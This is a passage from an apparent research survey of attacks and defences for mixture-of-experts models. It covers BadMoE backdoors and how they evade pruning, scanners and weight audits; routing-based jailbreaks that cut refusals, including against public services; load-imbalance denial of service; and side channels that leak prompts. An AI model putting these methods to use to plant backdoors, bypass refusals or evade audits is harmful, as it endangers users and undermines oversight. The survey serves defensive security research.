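| Before the defence | 92.0 / 63.6 | 91.7 / 93.3 |
| After pruning 10% of neurons | 88.4 / 61.2 | 88.1 / 92.8 |
| After fine-tuning that model | 91.5 / 4.5 | 91.1 / 35.2 |
| After pruning 30% of neurons | 74.5 / 62.1 | 73.8 / 91.5 |
| After fine-tuning that model | 90.8 / 4.1 | 90.1 / 31.4 |

Pruning lowered accuracy by up to 18 points and barely affected the backdoor. Te Lintelo and colleagues think the backdoor survived because the trigger sits in patches that matter for ordinary recognition, so the backdoor shares neurons with useful features. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor more than pruning did, but about a third of the triggered pictures were still misclassified. The first version of the paper had reported almost complete removal.

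The comparison with the corner square is uneven because that backdoor was much weaker to begin with. The fine-tuning also lasted only five passes, which the researchers chose as a realistic budget for a model of 14.7 billion parameters. They did not test whether more training would remove the rest. They propose defences that use the routing, such as dropping random patches or watching for an expert that is unusually active for one predicted class, but did not test them.

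### Removing or avoiding little-used experts

BadMoE places its backdoor in experts that the target task rarely uses, so a defender who knows this can remove those experts. Wang and colleagues tested two such defences, which need neither the trigger nor a trusted original model.

The first defence deletes every expert whose share of tokens falls below 25% in Mixtral or 12.5% in OLMoE. These very high thresholds equal the average expert's share in each model, so in every layer the defence deletes all experts with below-average use.

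The second defence, rerouting, keeps all the weights but blocks the least-used experts in each layer (two of eight in Mixtral and eight of 64 in OLMoE). The defender identifies these experts with 100 clean prompts. Tokens that would have gone to a blocked expert go to the highest-scoring expert still available.

In the table, the summary score measures word overlap with a reference summary, and the last column gives accuracy at sorting Amazon products.

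| Model | Defence | ASR (%) | Helpfulness (of 10) | Summary score | Product sorting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | None | 100.0 | 5.89 | 38.2 | 74.8 |
| Mixtral | Deletion | 0.0 | 3.27 | 29.8 | 46.3 |
| Mixtral | Rerouting | 18.0 | 5.30 | 36.0 | 56.3 |
| OLMoE | None | 100.0 | 5.43 | 31.6 | 52.0 |
| OLMoE | Deletion | 0.0 | 2.93 | 5.9 | 24.0 |
| OLMoE | Rerouting | 0.5 | 4.47 | 22.1 | 47.0 |

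Deletion stopped the backdoor but ruined the model for other work. Rerouting did less damage, but still a lot. Wang and colleagues write that rerouting harmed Mixtral more than OLMoE, but this is true only of product sorting. OLMoE lost more helpfulness and much more of its summary score.

Rerouting looks promising for models with many small experts, but neither of these defences was tested against an attacker who expected it. Such an attacker could infect more heavily used experts. In another experiment on Mixtral, infecting moderately used experts gave an ASR of 96.2% for the insult task and 97.6% for news, close to the results for little-used experts. On OLMoE, infecting moderately used experts lowered the ASR to 74.7% and 91.9%, but infecting the most-used experts gave 94.7% and 97.2%.

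Wang and colleagues also planted a backdoor in two OLMoE experts that ranked 35th and 55th of 64 by use on the target task. The backdoor worked on 99.8% of triggered prompts. Rerouting blocks only the eight least-used experts, so it would probably have blocked neither.

Counting how often the model uses each expert doesn't expose the infected ones. Even when all 800 film reviews in a test carried the trigger, the model still used the infected experts less than the median expert. The trigger is only two tokens long, so it has little effect on the totals.

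### Scanning for an unknown trigger

A scanner checks a checkpoint for backdoors before anyone uses it. BAIT, a general scanner for language models, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. A backdoored model has learned a fixed sequence of words, so given the first word, it may assign unusually high probability to the rest. BAIT tries many first words and scores the most suspicious continuation. A score of 0.9 or more counts as a detection.

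Wang and colleagues ran BAIT on Mixtral and OLMoE. Models backdoored with BadMoE scored 0.75 to 0.83, and clean models scored 0.71 to 0.86. On OLMoE the clean model scored higher in all three tasks, so lowering the detection threshold would not help. Two of the tasks were hard for BAIT because the attacker's output was a single label, such as "Positive", which leaves almost no sequence to follow. In the third task the output was a short insult, and BAIT still missed the backdoor.

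*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Microsoft's scanner Trigger in the Haystack, which prompts a model to reproduce poisoned training examples it has memorized, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by how they affect the model's attention and output. In one test on six models that write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. It may miss triggers that depend on context, particularly if the attacker has trained the model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger.

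*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger is an obsessive tone about a fictional series. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. BadMoE's trigger is a fixed pair of tokens, which suits the scanner better, but its training set contains few poisoned examples for the model to memorize. A test on a BadMoE checkpoint would be easy to run and would show whether the type of trigger or the number of poisoned examples matters more.

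*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) looks for internal features that different backdoors share. It evaluates six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, none of which has experts. In an MoE model, a backdoor's features might appear only in the output of a few experts, so defenders would have to choose carefully where to scan.

An operator can also monitor the model's internal vectors while it handles requests. Wang and colleagues tried clustering these vectors to separate triggered prompts from clean ones. This worked reliably when at least 10% of the prompts carried the trigger but failed at 1 to 5%, so an attacker who uses the trigger sparingly would escape detection.

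### Auditing a model under load

*Capacity Overflow* reports tests of four standard detectors for image models, including fine-pruning, on its backdoor, which stays inactive until the supplied code cuts one layer's capacity in large batches. The other three detectors work as follows:

- Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for the smallest patch that makes the model assign any picture to that class. A class with an unusually small patch is suspicious.
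- STRIP blends a picture with others. The label of an ordinary picture should become uncertain, while a strong trigger keeps producing the same label.
- Activation Clustering groups the vectors near the model's output and checks whether poisoned pictures form a separate group.

Fine-pruning did not expose the backdoor. The table gives the other scores, with the threshold for detection in the heading. Activation Clustering counts as detecting the backdoor only if both of its scores exceed their thresholds.

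| Model and dataset | Neural Cleanse (above 2.0) | STRIP (above 10%) | Clustering: separation (above 0.15), purity (above 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-MoE, ImageNet-100 | 1.94 | 4.5 | 0.124, 0.748 |
| V-MoE, traffic signs | 2.05, wrong class | 3.5 | 0.133, 0.771 |
| Swin-MoE, ImageNet-100 | 1.37 | 9.0 | 0.166, 0.736 |
| Swin-MoE, traffic signs | 2.62, wrong class | 4.0 | 0.258, 0.722 |

Several of these scores are close to the thresholds. Neural Cleanse also flagged both traffic-sign models, but it picked out a class other than the attacker's. The paper treats this as a false alarm caused by natural differences between classes. An auditor who rejected every flagged model would still have rejected both. Scores for clean versions of the models would show how often harmless models are rejected this way.

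All the tests used batches of 32, a capacity factor of 1.05 and the standard dispatch order. The backdoor was almost entirely inactive under these conditions, which were even safer than those the attacker's code sets for small batches. The results therefore show that the attack evades an audit run under the wrong conditions, but they don't show whether the detectors could find the backdoor once it is active.

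The paper recommends workload-aware audits, which repeat the tests over a range of batch sizes and capacity settings. At the lowest capacities, the trigger would be active, and it is a small bright square in a fixed place, the kind Neural Cleanse was designed to find. The auditor would need to compare the results with those of a clean model under the same settings, because dropping most of a layer's tokens also causes ordinary errors.

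Repeating an audit across capacity factors and dispatch orders takes much more computation. Five capacity factors and two dispatch orders make ten settings, so Neural Cleanse would need 1,000 searches instead of 100 for a model with 100 classes. An auditor who reads the code could limit the tests to the lowest capacity it allows. If the auditor treats the code as a black box, they have to vary the batch size, and the code sets the capacity.

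An attacker could set the backdoor to activate only above the largest batch size that auditors usually try. An auditor who recorded every layer's capacity during normal operation would be harder to evade, because they could see a limit tighten in one layer as batches grew, even without the trigger.

### Comparing the model with a trusted original

If a published model is a fine-tuned version of a well-known one, the defender can obtain the original from its developer and compare the two. Wang and colleagues tested this on a Mixtral model trained to sort news, in which BadMoE had altered two experts in layer 12. They also made a harmless version by training the same parts of the model without the poisoned examples.

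The researchers ran 200 clean prompts through the models and measured how far the backdoored and harmless versions had each drifted from the original. They compared the router's probabilities, its choice of experts, and the length of the experts' output vectors. The AUROC, a measure of how well a score separates two groups, is here the chance that a random prompt scores higher on the backdoored version than on the harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The researchers set the alarm threshold on separate prompts so that about 5% of scores from the harmless version would exceed it.

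| Drift from the original in | AUROC | Prompts flagged, backdoored version | Prompts flagged, harmless version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router probabilities | 0.43 | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Choice of experts | 0.49 | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Length of expert outputs | 0.88 | 55.0% | 1.0% |
| All three combined | 0.73 | 13.0% | 8.5% |

Router scores are useless against BadMoE, which makes sense because the attack leaves the router's weights unchanged. The length of the experts' outputs is much more informative, and adding the router scores to it makes the result worse.

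The 55% figure, however, is a share of prompts, while someone deciding whether to trust a model needs to know how often the test is right about whole models. With only one backdoored version and one harmless version, a difference on many prompts could reflect a peculiarity of a single training run. An auditor would need many harmless versions to learn how much the outputs normally change.

The comparison located the two altered experts, which had the largest changes whether measured by weights or by output length. But this doesn't show that the changes are malicious, because the harmless version had been trained in the same places, so an auditor still has to work out what the experts learned. Across six settings, the typical change in BadMoE's weights was almost the same size as in harmless training (a ratio of 1.001), and it was larger in only three.

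The location of the changes may still be a useful clue. A developer who trains only a few experts for a task would normally choose ones that the task uses, so changes confined to two little-used experts deserve an explanation. An attacker who expected this audit could train all the experts instead, which worked almost as well in the insult test (96.3% on Mixtral and 99.8% on OLMoE). Wang and colleagues did not test the audit against such an attacker.

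Router scores might be more useful against other attacks. Zhang and colleagues retrain the router, so comparing it with the original would reveal changed weights, but ordinary fine-tuning can change them too. During training, they also run the clean and altered routers on the same text, presumably to keep normal routing similar, so an auditor who tests only clean prompts might see little difference.

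Wang and colleagues also tried to detect triggered prompts as they arrived by combining the three measures. The combination achieved an AUROC of 0.58 and caught 9% of triggered prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A monitor that checks individual tokens might do better. In the insult test on DeepSeekMoE, the trigger raised the typical output size of one infected expert from 0.3 to 4.6, but on Mixtral, the model used for the audit, the largest rise was only from 0.7 to 1.3. An attacker could penalize large outputs during training, but the trigger would then have to send more of its weight to the infected experts to have the same effect.

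Restoring the original weights of the altered experts removes the backdoor, as the interventions on BadMoE showed, but the defender must first find those experts. Restoring the same number of other experts left the ASR at 98% or more. If the download is supposed to be an exact copy of a well-known model, comparing its checksum (a short fingerprint of the file) with the original's reveals any change. This check doesn't work for a fine-tuned model, whose file is supposed to differ from the original.

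*Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) presents MIST, a detector that learns how harmless updates change a model's internal signals. It compares an updated model with a clean reference and flags updates that depart from the usual pattern. Averaged across four datasets, it classified 95% of models correctly after one round of fine-tuning and 89% after several. A similar collection of harmless and backdoored MoE models would provide the comparison that the BadMoE audit lacks.

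*SafeMoE*, a 2026 conference paper, adds a penalty during fine-tuning when the router's weights for the experts drift from those of the trusted original model, so that harmful requests still reach the experts that produce refusals. On OLMoE, this reduced a harmfulness score after training on harmful data from 62.0 to 5.0, with less than 1% loss on the intended task. The method suits a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data. The experiments used harmful training data without a trigger, and the penalty would probably do little against BadMoE, which can plant its backdoor while the router stays frozen.

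## Experiments that change the route at run time

A finished model can also behave differently when its tokens take a different route, even if it has no backdoor. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests. If those refusals depend on a few experts or routers, an attacker may only need to keep tokens away from them.

Researchers have changed the route at run time in two ways. Some override the routing inside an open model that they run themselves. Others leave the model unchanged and search for input text that leads the router to choose different experts, which is the only option for a customer of a public service.

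### Overriding the routing in an open model

*SAFEX* (2025) identified a few experts that seemed to control refusals in each of four open models, then disabled them. It also tested the unaltered models on jailbreaks, which are harmful requests reworded to get past safety training. The last three columns give the percentage of requests that each model refused.

| Model | Number of experts disabled | Unaltered model | With those experts disabled | Unaltered model, jailbreaks |
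|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 93.6 | 71.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 of 1,440 | 87.4 | 65.0 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 5 of 1,728 | 85.2 | 64.4 | 52.4 |
| Mixtral | 2 of 256 | 70.8 | 51.2 | 47.0 |

Removing fewer than 1% of its experts cut each model's refusals by about a quarter. The choice of experts mattered, since removing 15 less carefully chosen experts from Qwen3 lowered refusals by only 7 points. Jailbreaks, which need no access to the model's internals, lowered refusals more in every case.

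Jailbreaks cut refusals by 48 points in this version of Qwen3 and by 28 points in a version without experts. *SAFEX* attributes the difference to the architecture, but the version without experts uses about ten times as many parameters for each token, which could also explain it.

In the 2026 conference paper *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues studied routers instead of experts. Interfering with five routers in DeepSeek-V2-Lite raised the attack success rate (ASR) from below 20% to 79%. A more detailed search for harmful routes reached an average ASR across four model families of 90% on one standard set of requests and 98% on another. The experts' weights did not change, so safety training had not removed their ability to produce harmful answers.

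Other researchers doubt that refusals depend on particular experts. *GateBreaker* (2025) found that safety behaviour in two models was spread unevenly over many experts, and suggests that a dedicated "safety expert" may not exist. *RASET* (2026) found that routing depended mostly on a request's topic, while the decision to refuse seemed to happen inside the experts. Small changes to those experts weakened refusals but left the routing mostly unchanged.

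These findings are compatible. An expert that handles a dangerous topic may also have learned to refuse requests about it. Either sending the tokens to other experts or altering that expert would then avoid the refusal.

Overriding the routes adds little to the threat. It saves an attacker a training run, but anyone who can do it to an open model already has the weights and could retrain the model instead. In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on a few hundred harmful examples, which raised the attack success rate on harmful requests from between 6% and 61% to between 53% and 94%. The routing experiments are more useful to defenders, who can learn from them where safety training has left gaps.

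### Steering the route with text alone

*RouteHijack* (Xu, Belguith and colleagues, 2026) searches for a short piece of text that steers tokens away from experts associated with refusals and towards experts associated with harmful answers. The search needs white-box access to an open model, but not to the target model. The attacker then only has to add the text to a request.

On seven open models and 313 harmful requests, the average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 7.1% to 69.3%. Individual models ranged from 34.7% for Phi-3.5-MoE to 89.1% for DeepSeekMoE. An older search method that ignores routing reached 21.9%. Adding the text to ordinary test questions lowered average scores by only 1.3 points, so the models remained coherent.

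Two methods that override experts directly did worse, at 17.0% and 33.3%, although direct control should be more powerful than text. Xu and colleagues found that the overrides often turned the output into gibberish. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that better-chosen overrides can avoid this.

The search also directly discourages the wording of refusals, so it is harder to tell how much of the success comes from routing. On average, the added text cut the router's weight on the refusal-related experts by 29% at the end of the request. In Hunyuan-A13B that weight rose by 5%, but the attack still succeeded on 72.2% of requests. Xu and colleagues explain that Hunyuan's routing shifted later, once the model had begun to comply. In that case, the shift may have been a result of the harmful answer rather than its cause.

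A second test, which used a cruder method to choose the target experts, gives better evidence for the role of routing. The average attack success rate fell to 30.5%, so the choice of experts matters, even if it does not account for the whole effect.

The text also worked on sibling models, which the original developers or others had trained further from the same or a closely related base. Across five siblings, it raised average ASR from 27.7% to 61.2% without a new search. One sibling already gave harmful answers to 88.9% of the requests before the attack. Excluding that model, average ASR rose from 12.4% to 52.6%, a larger increase than in the published averages. ASR after the attack was lowest on a version of Qwen3 that reasons before it answers, where it rose from 0.6% to 27.8%.

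Xu and colleagues also attacked three open models that read images, and the average attack success rate rose from 2.5% to 38.7%. On the largest, Qwen3.5-122B, the rate rose from 0% to 31.7%.

### Transfer to public services

Fei, He and colleagues (2026) tested six public services in *MISROUTER*. For each one, they prepared the text on an open model from the same developer, then sent it to the service in an ordinary request. The search runs entirely on the open model, so the attacker does not need to query the service repeatedly to refine the text.

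The paper compares the method with four existing prompt attacks and also combines it with one of them. The published percentages are consistent with tests of 50 requests from one benchmark and 60 from another. The table converts them to the number of harmful answers out of 110 requests per service. The "best existing attack" is whichever of the four did best on that service.

| Service | Plain request | Best existing attack | Routing attack alone | Routing attack combined with an existing one |
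|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 0 | 13 | 1 | 12 |
| Qwen-Plus (Alibaba) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen-Turbo (Alibaba) | 2 | 27 | 7 | 32 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Mistral-Large-2512 (Mistral AI) | 7 | 103 | 10 | 104 |
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3-0324 (DeepSeek) | 1 | 98 | 3 | 99 |
| All six, of 660 | 10 | 246 | 25 | 262 |

The routing attack alone succeeded on about 4% of requests. Combining it with an existing attack raised that attack's average success rate from 35% to 39.7%, so the routing text added about 5 points. An attacker who picked the best existing attack for each service would have reached 37%. Fei and colleagues emphasize a larger increase, from 20.8% to 39.7%, but the 20.8% is an average over all four existing attacks, one of which almost never worked.

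Even this small gain may not come from routing. Microsoft describes Phi-4 as a dense model, which has no experts, although Fei and colleagues list it among the MoE services. The added text helped on Phi-4 too, so it must have worked there in some other way. On GPT-4o mini, whose architecture OpenAI has not published, the combined attack did slightly worse than the best existing one.

The method transfers better between closely related models. On fine-tuned versions of six open models, the existing attack succeeded on 47% of requests and the combined attack on 69%. A company that offers a lightly modified open model is therefore more exposed to the attack than one whose public service differs a lot from its open releases. When the researchers prepared the text on an exact copy of the target, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, the routing attack alone had a 24% success rate on one benchmark, compared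 with 2% for the best existing attack.

All six services use models older than the strongest ones of late 2026, so the results give little indication of how those would respond.

### Small changes to video that mislead a router

An attacker can manipulate the router of a vision model in another way, by changing every pixel slightly without making the picture look different. *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that recognize human actions in video clips. Each expert is a complete video classifier, and the router sends each clip to one of four experts.

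The attacker has white-box access and looks for a small change δ to a clip x that greatly changes the router's output R. The search tries to increase

‖R(x + δ) − R(x)‖² / ‖δ‖²

The ratio is the squared change in the router's output divided by the squared length of the change to the input. If a change of length 0.1 moves the output by 0.5, the ratio is 0.25 / 0.01 = 25. If the output moves by only 0.05, the ratio is 0.25. The strongest version of the attack also pushes the clip towards the expert that the router scores lowest, on the assumption that this expert will handle the clip badly.

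The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on altered examples so that it learns to classify them correctly. This usually treats the MoE model as a single unit, but Wang, Liu and colleagues train the router first, then the experts that the attack exposes as weak, and finally the whole model. At each stage they penalize changes in the output that are large relative to the change in the input.

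The table gives the percentage of clips classified correctly when the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 255.

| Training | No attack | Standard attack on the whole model | Attack on the router alone | Joint attack on the router and the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional adversarial training | 49.2 | 19.2 | 18.2 | 6.2 |
| New method | 54.3 | 36.4 | 51.9 | 34.0 |

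Attacking the router alone damaged the conventionally trained model as much as the standard attack on the whole model did. An older router attack had left a similar model with 42% accuracy, which would have made the router look fairly safe. The new training nearly eliminates the damage from the router attack, but the joint attack still lowers accuracy by 20 points. Both models misclassify about half of unaltered clips, so the experiment does not show whether the defence would preserve the accuracy of a good classifier.

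Here as well, attacks work better with access to the target. Clips altered using one type of expert network left accuracy at 20% on that type, but at 67% and 82% on two other types.

### Repairing more of the experts

Defences for language models try to make refusals depend less on the route. The most direct one gives extra safety training to the experts that refuse least. On Qwen1.5-MoE, Fei and colleagues found that this cut their attack's success rate from 96% to 30% on one benchmark and from 80% to 27% on the other. Raising the router's scores for the experts most associated with refusals cut the rates to 44% and 42%. They call both defences insufficient, which is fair, but the first stopped about two thirds of the attacks that had previously succeeded.

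Ordinary safety training doesn't necessarily repair the weak experts. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* reports that, after safety training of the whole model, OLMoE responded harmlessly to three kinds of jailbreak 99 to 100% of the time. When the researchers forced the tokens of each request back onto their original routes, the rate fell to between 54% and 61%. The training had worked partly by sending jailbreaks to safer experts, while other experts could still produce harmful answers.

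The proposed remedy, RASA, keeps the routing fixed while it trains the experts that successful jailbreaks activate most. When the original routes were restored, the RASA-trained model still responded harmlessly to 94 to 96% of the jailbreaks. The researchers also built an attack designed to avoid the repaired experts. It succeeded on 85% of requests to the original model, 60% after ordinary safety training and 12% after RASA.

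After RASA training against all three kinds of jailbreak, Qwen3 refused 24% of harmless questions that merely sounded sensitive, up from 5%. With ordinary safety training, it refused 50 to 97%. RASA training against one kind of jailbreak often failed to protect against another. An attack that adapts over several turns of conversation still succeeded about half the time, even against a version of RASA designed for conversations.

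Meng and colleagues put the safety training into the shared experts, which an attacker cannot route around. Their method, SEAL, trains at most 0.25% of the model's parameters. The table gives average ASR over four models, in percent.

| Attack | Without SEAL | With SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 28.8 | 6.9 |
| Jailbreaks | 55.5 | 40.5 |
| Malicious fine-tuning | 78.0 | 64.2 |
| Jailbreaks, with safety-related neurons in the routed experts disabled | 62.9 | 55.5 |

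SEAL works well on plain requests but much less well on determined attacks. Despite the last average, SEAL raised the ASR on two models with those neurons disabled, from 58.2% to 62.1% on GLM-4.7-Flash and from 38.2% to 49.1% on Qwen3.5. A shared expert that always runs therefore doesn't always make up for damage to the other experts. Meng and colleagues got a better result by combining SEAL with a defence for the router, which reduced the ASR to 4.8%, less than a fifth of the ASR with the router defence alone. SEAL can't protect models without shared experts, such as Mixtral.

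An operator can also steer routing towards safer experts at run time, without retraining the model. In the RASA experiments, SteerMoE, an existing method for doing this, raised the share of harmless responses by only 2 to 4 percentage points. *MASCing* (2026) uses the whole conversation to choose which experts to favour, and consistently outperformed SteerMoE against jailbreaks spread over several turns.

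*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) takes the opposite approach and concentrates hazardous knowledge in a few experts that the developer can remove. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous biological knowledge, where guessing gives 25%, Qwen3.5's score fell from 83.2% to 32.4%. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. An older method, which suppresses the knowledge without moving it, left the hazardous score higher, at 44.1%, but did not reduce the general score. On Gemma 4, the older method did better on both tests. But once the developer has deleted the removable experts from the model file, an attacker cannot reach them by changing the route.

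## Measurements of delay and leakage on serving hardware

A token's route affects the model's answer and also determines which processor does the work, and so how long other users wait. It also leaves traces that another program on the same machine may be able to read.

### Why a layer waits for its busiest processor

*Communication-Aware Placement and Pruning for Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (2026) explains that a large MoE model usually doesn't fit on a single device. Operators therefore use expert parallelism, which spreads each layer's experts over several processors. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) divides the work of such a layer into three steps. Each processor sends its tokens to the processors that hold their chosen experts, those processors run the experts, and the outputs return to the sender, which adds them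 up. The next layer needs the finished sums, so every processor waits for the slowest one.

Suppose four processors hold two experts each, and each of 400 tokens chooses two of the eight experts, making 800 assignments. If the router spreads the tokens evenly, each processor handles 200 assignments. If every token chooses the same two experts and both are on one processor, that processor handles all 800 while the other three do nothing. If each processor's time is proportional to the number of assignments it handles, the layer takes four times as long as with an even spread. If the two experts are on different processors, each of those processors handles 400, and the layer takes twice as long.

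Real slowdowns are smaller. Attention and other work take the same time whatever the router does, and ordinary text never spreads perfectly evenly.

### Overloading processors with repeated text

*RepetitionCurse* showed in December 2025 that an ordinary customer can cause this imbalance by sending a prompt that repeats one token. Two copies of a token normally reach the router with different vectors, because attention mixes in information from the tokens around them. When the surrounding tokens are all the same too, the vectors become nearly identical, and the router sends nearly every token to the same few experts. The load-balancing loss used in training does little to prevent this.

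The attacker needs only an account: they have no access to the weights, don't know how the service arranges its hardware, and don't care what the model answers. On the two models tested for this, the concentration appeared in prompts of 100 to 16,384 tokens and under five system prompts (the operator's instructions, which precede the user's text).

The researchers measured the delay on 13 open models, which they ran with vLLM on up to 32 NVIDIA A800 GPUs. They replaced half or all of 2,048 real chatbot prompts with repetitive ones and processed the resulting set in batches of 16,384 tokens. The table gives the time until the first token of the answer, relative to a run with ordinary prompts only.

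| Model | GPUs | Half the prompts repetitive | All repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 1.07 | 1.23 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | 1.31 | 1.75 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 1.61 | 2.48 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 8 | 1.50 | 1.91 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 | 1.07 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 1.12 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32 | 1.53 | 2.15 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 16 | 1.45 | 1.97 |

The two columns show different harms. In a half-repetitive batch, the ordinary users wait as long as the attacker does. A fully repetitive batch contains no ordinary users, but it occupies the hardware for longer and so delays everyone queued behind it.

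All the batches were the same size, so these figures measure the harm beyond what the same amount of ordinary text would cause. For Qwen3 on eight GPUs, an attacker who supplied half the traffic would delay other users by an extra 12%. Someone who can send that much text to a busy service could already slow it down considerably with ordinary text.

The paper also estimates how often a service would break a promise to answer 99% of requests within a set time. It assumes that waiting times follow a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If every wait grows by a factor r, the share of requests that still meet the limit is

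Φ(2.326 − ln r / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ describes how much waiting times vary. With r = 2.48 and σ = 0.74, this gives 86.4%, the worst case in the paper. But 2.48 comes from batches with no ordinary users in them. With Mixtral's figure for half-repetitive batches, 1.61, the same formula gives about 95%. Both are projections from a fitted curve, and the researchers did not count missed deadlines.

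### Where the overloaded experts sit

The attacker can't choose which experts a repeated token will overload, and doesn't know which processors hold them. On four GPUs, Mixtral has the layout of the example above. If the two experts the token favours in a layer were a random pair, they would share a GPU one time in seven. The busiest GPU would carry 4 times its even share when they did, but only about 2.3 times on average over all pairs. In the experiment, expert computation took 1.93 times as long.

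A supply-chain attacker who retrains the router, as Zhang and colleagues did, can pick the experts in advance.

Operators can also move experts between processors to even out the load. DeepSeek's balancer, EPLB, does this periodically based on recent traffic, for instance every ten minutes, and the layout stays fixed in between. The researchers tested it first with only ordinary prompts in its traffic history, and then with repetitive ones as well. They also designed a layout to counter the attack by separating the experts that attract the most repeated tokens.

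The table shows the load on the busiest GPU as a multiple of its even share, converted from their scores and averaged over layers and the vocabulary. The last column is the lowest value that moving experts could achieve if all tokens went to the same k experts. It equals the number of GPUs divided by k, with a minimum of 1.

| Model | GPUs | Balancer, ordinary traffic | Balancer, after seeing the attack | Layout designed against the attack | Lowest possible |
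|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |

The paper concludes that the balancer is insufficient, and these figures support that. They also show that better placement would rarely help much, because most loads are already close to the minimum. The main exception is Qwen3 on eight GPUs, where the special layout removes most of the excess. Llama-4-Scout uses one expert per token, so a repeated token overloads one GPU wherever that expert is placed. Copying a busy expert onto several GPUs would split its load, but Llama's unchanged figures suggest that the balancer in this test only moved experts.

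Filtering out repetitive prompts looks more promising than the researchers suggest. At 512 tokens, these prompts had a perplexity of 1.1, compared with 6.3 for program code and 15.8 for ordinary text. The researchers reject a filter because code also scores low and a second model would add delay. But the gap between 1.1 and 6.3 is wide, and a program could catch these prompts without any model by counting how often each token occurs. An attacker might then look for varied text that the router still sends mainly to a few experts, which the researchers did not test.

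A limit on expert capacity would also cap the delay, but users in a batch would again compete for places.

### Measurements on commercial services

The researchers also sent repetitive prompts to commercial services that offer eight MoE models. No other hardware study discussed here tested live services. For each model, they sent 100 repetitive and 100 ordinary prompts of the same length and asked for a single token in reply. The average wait rose from 2.1 seconds with ordinary prompts to 14.6 with repetitive ones for Kimi-Linear, from 2.6 to 8.1 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and from 2.0 to 3.9 for Llama-4-Scout.

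These are the attacker's own waiting times. The researchers spaced out their requests to avoid disrupting the services, so the test gives no evidence that other customers waited longer.

It is also unclear how much of the delay came from routing. GPT-OSS-120B took 4.5 times as long on the commercial service but at most 1.22 times as long in the laboratory. The service may spread the model's experts over more GPUs, or it may handle repetitive prompts differently for some other reason, such as an abuse filter. Sending the same prompts to a commercial model without experts would have helped separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such control.

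### Traces that experts leave in hardware

An attacker who shares a machine with the victim may be able to work out which experts ran by using side channels. These are measurable effects of a computation, such as its timing, that carry information about the data. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, CCS 2025) used the experts' activity to infer what people had asked a model and what it had answered.

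Routing depends on the subject of the text. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 353 of the 1,664 routed experts received significantly different numbers of tokens from prompts about the common cold than from prompts about haemophilia. For liver cancer and colon cancer, a more similar pair, the number was 85.

Answers leak in more detail than prompts because the model writes its answer one token at a time, which exposes the set of experts used for each token. The model processes a whole prompt at once, so an observer sees only how many of the prompt's tokens each expert received.

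Ding and colleagues built four channels. All of them require a program on the victim's machine that shares the model's software library with the victim.

| Hardware | What the attacker observes | Further access needed | What it reveals | Match with the true routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | How heavily the victim uses the caches | The same processor core | Tokens per expert | Correlation of 0.90 |
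| CPU | Which parts of the model are in memory | The same processor core | Experts for each output token | 99.2% of experts |
| GPU | Performance counters | NVIDIA's profiling tool | Tokens per expert | Correlation of 0.99 |
| GPU | Which memory addresses the GPU used recently | The same GPU | Experts for each output token | 94.3% of experts |

The attacker also needs a copy of the model. They run known text through it, record the routes, and train a classifier to predict the text from the routes. This took about an hour for prompts and 54 to 75 hours per dataset for answers.

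In the main prompt test, the attacker tried to identify which of 116 illnesses a synthetic health query mentioned. The next table gives the attacker's accuracy in percent on short prompts when the exact number of tokens per expert is known. Random guessing would be correct 0.9% of the time.

| Model | Experts per layer | Free text | Form the attacker knows | Form the attacker has not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
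| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 56.5 | 99.9 | 95.4 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 | 74.4 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| TinyMixtral | 4 | 9.5 | 47.3 | 16.6 |

With the real side channels, the attack inferred patients' private inputs to DeepSeek-V2-Lite with 99.8% accuracy on both the CPU and the GPU. This headline figure from the paper applies to short prompts that follow a known form. TinyMixtral leaked much less, probably because its four experts allow far fewer distinct patterns than DeepSeek-V2-Lite's 64.

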